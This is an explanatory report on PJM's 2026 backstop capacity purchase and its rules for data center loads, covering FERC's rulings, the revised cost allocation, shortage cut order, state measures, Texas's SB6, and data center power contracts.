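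PJM set no limit on individual offers, but the average price of everything it bought could not exceed $555. PJM calculated that the July auction would have reached almost the same price without its cap, adding $13.3 billion to the year's bill. Paying $555 only for 6,831 megawatts of new capacity would cost about $570 million a year more than paying the July auction price for it.

This makes the purchase a much cheaper way to attract new plants than lifting the cap, although customers could owe the top-ups for 15 years. The purchase also gives owners of old plants no additional reason to keep them open.

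### Who would have paid under the first rules

PJM would have divided the cost among distributors' areas according to how much it expected their summer demand to grow between 2026 and 2028. Those shares would have stayed fixed until 2043. If an area's expected data centers were never built, its customers would still have had to pay for the capacity bought to serve those data centers.

Within each area, the distributor would have assigned the cost to particular customers under rules set by its state. If the distributor didn't do so, PJM would have spread the cost across all demand in the area, including households. PJM's board wanted new large loads to pay but acknowledged that PJM could not bill individual data centers, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). The purchase therefore depended on state action, much as the interim service did.

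Data Center Frontier explained that a data center could have avoided early cuts by getting a share of the purchased capacity instead of signing its own contract. This would have suited a company that didn't want to negotiate with a power plant developer, though the company would have depended on its distributor for the share.

If a distributor did nothing, PJM would have billed everyone in the distributor's area but credited the capacity only to new large loads, so households would have helped pay to exempt data centers from early cuts. The credit lost its purpose in October, when FERC rejected the interim service.

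### FERC accepts the purchase but suspends it

On 29 September, the day before bidding was due to open, FERC accepted the proposal but suspended it for five months, the longest suspension the Federal Power Act allows. It also ordered a paper hearing, based on written arguments instead of live testimony. According to Duwve, an energy lawyer, the hearing was to cover the division of costs, the collateral that load-serving entities would post, and what a transmission owner would owe if it left PJM. FERC encouraged PJM to avoid the hearing by filing a better version of the proposal.

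*FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC focused on how to divide the costs. In the spring, Jefferies had questioned how PJM could charge the biggest cloud companies without also charging existing customers. The first rules didn't solve that problem, because households would pay wherever distributors failed to assign the cost.

The Department of Energy formally backed FERC's recommendations on 9 October. *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) called for an urgent purchase based on accurate and transparent information about demand, with large users paying for the new supply. The administration was now supporting FERC's delay of a purchase that the administration itself had demanded in January.

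The collateral would also have been large, at $1.5 million for each megawatt of capacity assigned to a load-serving entity. At a top-up of $230 per megawatt-day, the entity would pay about $1.26 million per megawatt over all 15 years, so the collateral would have exceeded the entire expected bill. PJM had some reason to require this much, since the auction price could fall and other load-serving entities would have to cover a default. But a small supplier might have struggled to post it.

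After months of losing patience, FERC's chair, Laura Swett, criticized what she called the PJM "mess." In April she said she was "perplexed" by PJM's plan for the purchase, and the board later moved the bidding forward to September. At PJM's annual meeting in May, she said that if PJM could not run fair markets and keep the grid reliable across such a large territory, "perhaps it simply has grown too big to function" (Argus Media's *FERC chair questions PJM’s ability to function* (2026)). In July she warned that FERC would assert its authority if PJM failed to propose fundamental changes (Tamborrino, Camacho and Aton's *FERC warns PJM’s power market players against inaction* (2026)).

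Some of that criticism is fair. PJM knew that the division of costs was the most contested part of the purchase, and it still filed rules that could make households pay. But charging only data centers also requires help from the states, which neither PJM nor FERC can provide.

### The revised plan

PJM filed a new version on 29 October. Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM Fixes Data Center Power Auction, Aims for March 2027 Restart* (2026) reported that the new version fixed all three problems largely as FERC had suggested. PJM kept the 15-year limit and the $555 average.

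The main change was to how costs would be divided. PJM (2026) would now base each area's share on the growth of its large loads from the actual 2026 summer peak to the 2028/2029 forecast. Distributors would have to report how much of that growth was firm. Growth in ordinary household demand would no longer increase an area's share.

PJM also lowered the collateral and required load-serving entities that left its territory to keep paying for their share of the purchase. It removed an exemption that had let some municipal utilities and cooperatives opt out. Developers would get more time to fix problems in their offers.

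The two invented distributors from earlier, Lakeside and Ridgeway, show how the new division works. Suppose PJM buys 100 megawatts from a plant at $555 per megawatt-day, or about $20.3 million a year. At the July auction price, about $11.9 million of that comes from the normal auction, and customers across PJM share that cost under both versions. Lakeside and Ridgeway, the only two areas sharing the top-up in this example, split the remaining $8.4 million.

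| | Lakeside | Ridgeway |
|---|---|---|
| Expected growth in all demand | 600 MW | 400 MW |
| Firm growth in large loads | 400 MW | 100 MW |
| Yearly top-up, first rules | $5.0 million (60%) | $3.4 million (40%) |
| Yearly top-up, revised rules | $6.7 million (80%) | $1.7 million (20%) |

Ridgeway pays half as much under the revised rules because most of its expected growth comes from smaller customers and data centers without firm plans. But its households could still pay part of the cost, because PJM's October announcement included no change to the rule that spreads unassigned costs across everyone. If households account for 40% of the area's peak demand and the distributor doesn't assign the cost to data centers, they would pay about $1.3 million a year under the first rules. If that rule remains, they would pay about $0.7 million under the revised ones.

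### From 6,831 megawatts to 630

PJM said in October that it would recalculate the target with newer information. Jefferies analysts said the purchase could then be as small as 630 megawatts because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large loads (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). That would be about 0.4% of the region's reliability requirement. At $555 per megawatt-day, the top-ups would cost about $53 million a year.

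If lower forecasts explain the whole reduction, utilities cut about 6,600 megawatts, or about 4%, from the expected peak for 2028/2029. The forecast cuts could be smaller, since private contracts also reduce the target. Jefferies' estimate covers the whole region, so it doesn't show which utilities cut the most or why.

One possible explanation is the utilities' incentives. When a utility includes a speculative data center in its normal forecast, it raises the whole region's requirement, and customers elsewhere share the cost. Under the revised purchase, each megawatt of firm growth a utility reports raises its own area's share of the costs, which could continue until 2043. In April, Ascend Analytics' *Key Implications of PJM’s Newly Released Proposal for its Backstop Procurement Process* predicted that forecasts might become more conservative, and the purchase much smaller, once forecasts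 had financial consequences. The consultancy's prediction fits what happened, but doesn't prove that cost was the reason.

### Was the shortage overstated?

Some of the forecast demand was probably overstated. Energy Connects' *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom* reported that PJM executives had been warning that utilities' forecasts were unreasonably high. Forecasts can also fall when a developer that has approached several utilities chooses a site, because the other utilities can drop the project even though the real demand remains. R Street Institute's *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts*, a think tank's commentary, argued that lower forecasts cast doubt on utilities' past assumptions and that PJM should check their large load figures more closely.

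But a project without a firm commitment can still get built, sometimes in little more than a year. Distributors will report their firm growth before 1 March 2027, about 15 months before the 2028/2029 delivery year begins, so some data centers they leave out could be running when that year starts. A target of 630 megawatts would therefore be a better measure of committed demand than of the shortage PJM might face.

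Other projects may only be delayed. If a data center's opening slips from 2028 to 2030, the target for 2028/2029 falls, but PJM will still need capacity for it two years later. PJM's January 2026 forecast followed this pattern, with slightly lower demand in the near term and faster growth over 20 years. A delay would still help by giving new power plants time to open.

PJM's requirement for the next main auction, which covers 2029/2030, is about 9,500 megawatts more than the supply it secured in July. Removing 6,600 megawatts of peak demand would lower the requirement by about 6,100 megawatts, leaving the region roughly 3,400 megawatts short. Even if the smaller forecast is right and the same projects are absent for another year, the shortage would probably continue unless more supply arrived.

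Some demand may also have moved. A company could build in another region, or in an area of PJM where the utility arranges its own capacity and takes no part in the purchase. The second move would lower PJM's target, but the data center would still be on the same regional grid. There is little evidence that either has happened on a large scale, and duplicate or uncommitted projects seem a likelier explanation for most of the cut. If the missing demand reappears for 2030 or 2031 in the new long-term forecast that PJM normally publishes each January, much of it was only delayed.

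### The position at the start of December

PJM had bought no capacity through the backstop purchase by the start of December. FERC's usual 60-day period to act on the revised filing ends on 28 December. PJM plans to take bids from 1 to 28 March 2027, set the final target on 28 April and announce the winners on 10 May.

PJM had wanted to finish the backstop purchase before the main auction for 2029/2030, which was due to open on 9 December, but the delay reversed that order. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* that in November the market monitor and state consumer advocates called for delaying the main auction until data centers were removed from the forecast. They argued that holding it in December threatened reliability and could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

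Their request makes sense if PJM is about to use a much lower forecast for the backstop purchase. It would be hard to justify charging customers in December for data centers that utilities won't call firm in March. But with supply at its July level, PJM would have to cut its peak demand forecast by about 10,300 megawatts to eliminate the 2029/2030 shortfall. A smaller cut would probably leave the price at its cap and save customers little.

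## October to December 2026: who would be cut in a shortage now

At the start of December 2026, the first PJM customers to lose power in a shortage would still be those paid to accept cuts. FERC's October ruling left the old emergency steps in place. On 16 November, PJM filed plans for connecting data centers faster and for keeping them connected during faults, but neither replaced the interim service. A request for rehearing would not change this by itself, because the Federal Power Act keeps an order in force while FERC reconsiders it, unless FERC suspends it.

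### A shortage on 1 June 2027

The interim service would have covered only data centers that opened after 1 June 2027, so it would have covered none on that day, and the ruling would not affect who was cut in a shortage then. PJM's forecast implies that data center demand will grow by about 5,000 megawatts a year, so by the summer of 2028 the plan might have meant that a few thousand megawatts of that demand would be cut first.

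Suppose PJM is 8,000 megawatts short on that first afternoon. In the table, demand response delivers the same share of its commitment as it did in summer 2025, and lowering the voltage saves as much power as it did in PJM's recent test. The other figures are invented.

| Step | Megawatts gained | Still short |
|---|---|---|
| Demand response | 5,200 | 2,800 |
| Extra output from plants and emergency purchases | 500 | 2,300 |
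| Data centers switch to backup generators | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Lower voltage | 1,100 | 200 |
| Outages | 200 | 0 |

The last 200 megawatts would be enough for 100,000 to 200,000 homes. Local utilities would choose which circuits to cut, and a data center with its own high-voltage connection could well stay on.

The third step depends on an emergency order from the Department of Energy. Without it, air permits could keep many of the generators off, and the outages in this example could grow to 1,200 megawatts, equivalent to at least 600,000 homes. The department would probably issue the order, since it let the Texas grid operator call on backup generators at data centers during a winter storm in January 2026.

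Because FERC rejected the separate rules for new data centers, a data center that opens in July 2027 would switch to backup power at the same point in a shortage as one that opened in 2020. Both would switch after demand response is used, though PJM wanted the newer one to switch earlier.

### What PJM's states have done

States can decide that data centers lose power first when a utility has to order outages. Most of their work on data centers so far has been about money.

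| State | Measure | Size of customer | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Dominion rate class, approved November 2025 | 25 MW or more | 14-year contracts with minimum payments |
| Ohio | AEP Ohio data center tariff, approved July 2025 | Above 25 MW | Payment for at least 85% of the power requested, for up to 12 years |
| Pennsylvania | Model tariff that the utility commission proposed in November 2025 | 50 MW or more | Minimum payments and financial security |
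| Maryland | Next Generation Energy Act, 2025 | 100 MW or more, with steady use | Separate rates that protect other customers from the costs |
| New Jersey | Bill introduced in 2025 | 100 MW or more | A special tariff for data centers |

These measures can still make a shortage less likely. After Ohio's regulators approved the AEP Ohio tariff, requests from data centers in the utility's territory fell from more than 30,000 megawatts to about 13,000. Developers were evidently less sure of their plans once they had to pay for them. But a minimum bill does not require a data center to lose power before other customers in a shortage.

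In June 2026, state regulators still saw a need to work out rules on who is cut first. Some data centers may already be among the first to be cut, because a utility can agree on interruption terms with a single customer, and such contracts are often confidential.

Virginia has set a date of 1 February 2027 for its model rules on cutting power to data centers before wider outages. The rules conflicted with PJM's August plan but fit the existing procedure well. In the last step of that procedure, PJM would order Dominion to cut a given number of megawatts, as it can now, and Dominion would start with the data centers.

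A utility has five minutes to carry out an order to cut power, and a data center may need longer to start its generators and switch its equipment to them in an orderly way. Dominion could prepare the sites when PJM issues its earlier warning that outages may follow. Dominion would also need a way to disconnect a site that didn't respond.

The model rules would not bind anyone until utilities or regulators adopted them, and four months is a short time for that. They would also protect only customers in Virginia. If PJM's Maryland zones were short of power, Maryland's utilities would follow their own plans, even though the region's largest group of data centers is just across the Potomac.

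### How Texas did it

Texas put its rule into law with Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025. The law covers customers seeking a new or larger connection whose demand at one site would reach 75 megawatts, a threshold the state's utility commission can lower. It applies to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which carries about 90% of the state's electricity demand.

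As supply runs out, ERCOT can have utilities order these customers to switch to their backup generators or reduce their demand. It can do this only at sites whose generators can meet at least half of their demand, and only after it has used almost all the reserves and demand reductions available through its market.

If ERCOT still has to order outages, utilities must be able to include the large sites. Those that connect after 31 December 2025 need equipment that lets the utility cut their power, except for critical industrial customers and critical natural gas facilities. The law does not require utilities to cut power to every data center before they cut power to any home.

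PJM wanted to cut uncovered data centers before calling on demand response, while ERCOT in Texas has to use its paid resources first. The Texas law doesn't exempt a site for bringing new supply, but it requires ERCOT to set up a program that pays large customers to reduce their demand ahead of an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice.

Texas could impose these rules because the Federal Power Act leaves retail service to the states. Pennsylvania and Ohio have the same authority over retail service. But ERCOT's grid lies within Texas and has only limited links to other states, so FERC doesn't regulate its wholesale market or transmission rates. The Texas commission oversees both ERCOT and the utilities, so one law could set when ERCOT gives the order and how the utilities carry it out.

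PJM is a company operating under rules that FERC approves, and FERC doubted its authority over this one. Pennsylvania's legislature could copy the part of the Texas law that requires utilities to install disconnection equipment and cut data centers before neighborhoods. But it could not tell PJM when to call for the cut, and its law would not apply to data centers in Ohio.

### PJM's November plan for new connections

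PJM's main filing of 16 November resulted from FERC's June order on large loads. In August, FERC (2026) put that case on hold for 90 days so that PJM could propose its own changes. PJM met the deadline, so the case stays on hold until FERC decides otherwise. If FERC rejects the new proposal, it can resume the June case.

PJM calls the proposal Fast Energization. Under it, PJM would study new power plants and new large loads together and cut the expected time from two years to one, according to PJM (2026). PJM now studies power plants in one process and handles transmission service for large loads in others.

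A joint study could save money on power lines. Suppose a 300-megawatt data center and a 300-megawatt gas plant want to connect near each other. Separate studies might show that the data center needs a new line to bring in power and that the plant needs one to send power out. A joint study could show that the plant can supply the data center and that neither line is needed, at least while the plant is running.

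In August, Bielak (2026), in *Show Cause for Large Loads Framework*, outlined how PJM might fit the work into 12 months. The outline was still subject to change:

- **Three months of screening.** PJM would run three to five quick rounds of tests, each lasting two to three weeks. After each round, a developer would see the estimated cost of the necessary grid upgrades and either withdraw or put up more money.
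- **Eight months of full study.** PJM and the transmission owners would run the tests that they can't shorten, such as whether the grid stays stable after a fault.
- **One month to complete the agreement.** PJM would issue the final list of upgrades, with updated costs and construction times.

By the end of the three-month screening, a developer would have to post security for all of the estimated upgrade costs. Having that much money at risk should discourage companies from requesting power for the same data center in several places. FERC's June order also called for customers to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the region, and the Texas law has a comparable rule for requests within Texas.

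PJM's plan also gives states clearer figures on the grid costs that data centers cause, so that states can charge data centers for them. Leaving the charges to the states respects the division of authority that caused the interim service to fail.

However, the study is about whether the grid can carry the power, not whether the region has enough of it. Bielak said PJM was handling supply through the backstop purchase and the interim service. By mid-October, FERC had suspended the purchase and rejected the service.

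PJM's new process would put data centers in a queue similar to the one the market monitor had wanted, but a data center could get an agreement and leave the queue while the region was still short of supply.

None of this will help by June 2027. PJM asked FERC to allow 60 days for comments and to rule within 120 days, by mid-March. The new process would then start in late 2027, and the first group of projects would finish it in 2029, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM Fast Energization* (2026). Any power plant in that group would still have to be built after that.

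### Cuts that customers agree to

The same filing would create transmission services for data centers willing to limit their use of the grid. PJM had told FERC it would build on the services already in development for data centers beside power plants. FERC's June ruling on those services, *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026), is therefore a good guide to how the new ones might work.

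| Service | What the customer may draw from the grid | When PJM may cut it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary service | All the power it needs | With other customers |
| Interim non-firm service | Its full demand while PJM waits for grid upgrades | Before demand response |
| Firm contract demand | Up to an agreed amount | With other customers |
| Non-firm contract demand | Up to an agreed amount, when the grid has room | Before demand response |
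| PJM's rejected plan | All the power it needs | Before demand response, if its distributor chose it |

A 300-megawatt data center with a 250-megawatt gas plant on its site could sign up for 50 megawatts of firm contract demand and rely on the plant for the rest. If the plant failed, the data center would be limited to 50 megawatts from the grid plus whatever its batteries and backup generators could supply, so PJM would not have to plan for it to draw all 300 megawatts from the grid at once.

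Customers on the interim and non-firm services have almost exactly the same place in the order of cuts as uncovered data centers would have had under the August plan. FERC approved that place in June for customers who asked for it, but expressed doubts about it in October. When Constellation, which owns nuclear plants, objected to cutting interim customers during a capacity shortage, FERC replied partly that these customers pay no capacity charge.

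PJM might have taken another part of the June ruling as a warning about its August plan. In it, FERC cited its December 2025 finding that the interim service could not reasonably continue until PJM solved the supply problems that a new data center added to. The service could last only until the grid upgrades were ready. PJM's August plan again tied early cuts to the supply shortage, this time for customers who had not volunteered.

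Two trade groups, Advanced Energy United and the Solar Energy Industries Association, complained that PJM had not said what would trigger a cut or how often cuts might occur. They predicted that customers who couldn't estimate the risk would choose ordinary service. FERC let PJM leave those details to its manuals and to individual agreements, because operators need room to respond to an emergency. The August plan was just as vague about how much notice customers would get and how long cuts would last, but its customers could not have chosen ordinary service instead.

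The voluntary terms also give PJM more control over each site. The August plan set no penalty for a data center that ignored its distributor. Under the June terms, PJM can end a customer's agreement for either contract demand service after the customer twice fails to follow an order to cut, according to *Overview of June 18 Co-Located Load and Large Load Show Cause Orders* (Stanisz, 2026). PJM can also suspend service for up to 120 days if the equipment that limits a site's power use doesn't work properly.

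PJM also wants a site that combines firm and non-firm contract demand to take them through separate cables, so that operators can cut one without the other. Constellation called this discriminatory and said it would cause delays. Separate cables would let PJM know which megawatts it was cutting, whereas under the August plan it would have known only the total for each distributor.

In its June order on large loads, FERC asked whether PJM should be able to disconnect them remotely when necessary to keep the transmission system reliable, such as in an emergency that could damage equipment. This would give PJM more direct control over data centers than anything in the August plan. But FERC only asked about the idea, and its concern was the safety of the grid rather than which customers deserve scarce power.

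How much these services would help in a shortage depends on how many data centers choose them. The companies most likely to choose them are those facing a long wait for a new power line. They would probably cluster where the lines are weakest, and many would switch to ordinary service once the lines were upgraded.

Under the permanent versions, a data center that takes firm contract demand can't switch that portion to non-firm for five years. FERC wanted to prevent companies from switching based on what they expected capacity to cost.

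FERC also told PJM to reconsider its proposed start date of June 2029 for the services beside power plants.

### What data center companies are doing

Data center companies have been buying power, though much of it comes from existing plants. In January 2026, Meta agreed to buy nuclear power from Vistra for 20 years. The deal includes 2,176 megawatts from two operating plants in Ohio, Perry and Davis-Besse, and 433 megawatts from upgrades at those plants and at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania. Vistra expects to finish the upgrades by the end of 2034.

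Only the upgrades, which provide 433 megawatts or about a sixth of the total, add to the region's supply. Under PJM's rejected rules, only those megawatts could have counted toward an exemption from early cuts. Long contracts may still help keep old plants open, which is useful in a region that has lost so many, but they don't give PJM more power than it has today.

Meta has also turned to on-site generation. In 2025, the pipeline company Williams agreed to build about 400 megawatts of gas plants for the large AI campus Meta is building in New Albany, Ohio. Williams put the cost at about $1.6 billion and planned to have the plants running in the second half of 2026. That is much faster than ordering a large turbine and waiting for a grid connection, and it reduces the power the campus needs from other plants.

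On-site supply helps the region less when it comes from a plant that already serves the grid. If part of the plant serves a data center without ordinary transmission service, FERC requires the owner to give up the right to deliver that part's power to the grid. If a 1,000-megawatt plant commits 400 megawatts to a data center this way, PJM no longer has to serve 400 megawatts of demand, but it also loses 400 megawatts of supply. A plant owner can also leave PJM's grid entirely and supply the data center alone, as Stanisz notes. The data center would then have no backup from the grid.

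Power plant developers say they could build more if data centers signed contracts with them. Thomas counted more than 55 gigawatts of generation that had cleared PJM's connection process by June (*In PJM, power developers are ready to build*, 2026). Thomas leads a trade group of power producers, which has an interest in more contracts, but the claim is plausible because the auction sets a price for only one year, which gives lenders little certainty.

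PJM has begun approving projects through its faster track for power plants. In early October it approved 2.1 gigawatts from two Engie battery projects and a 455-megawatt upgrade to an LS Power gas plant. PJM expects them to be running by mid-2029 (Howland, 2026, *PJM approves fast-track interconnection for 2.1 GW from Engie, LS Power*).
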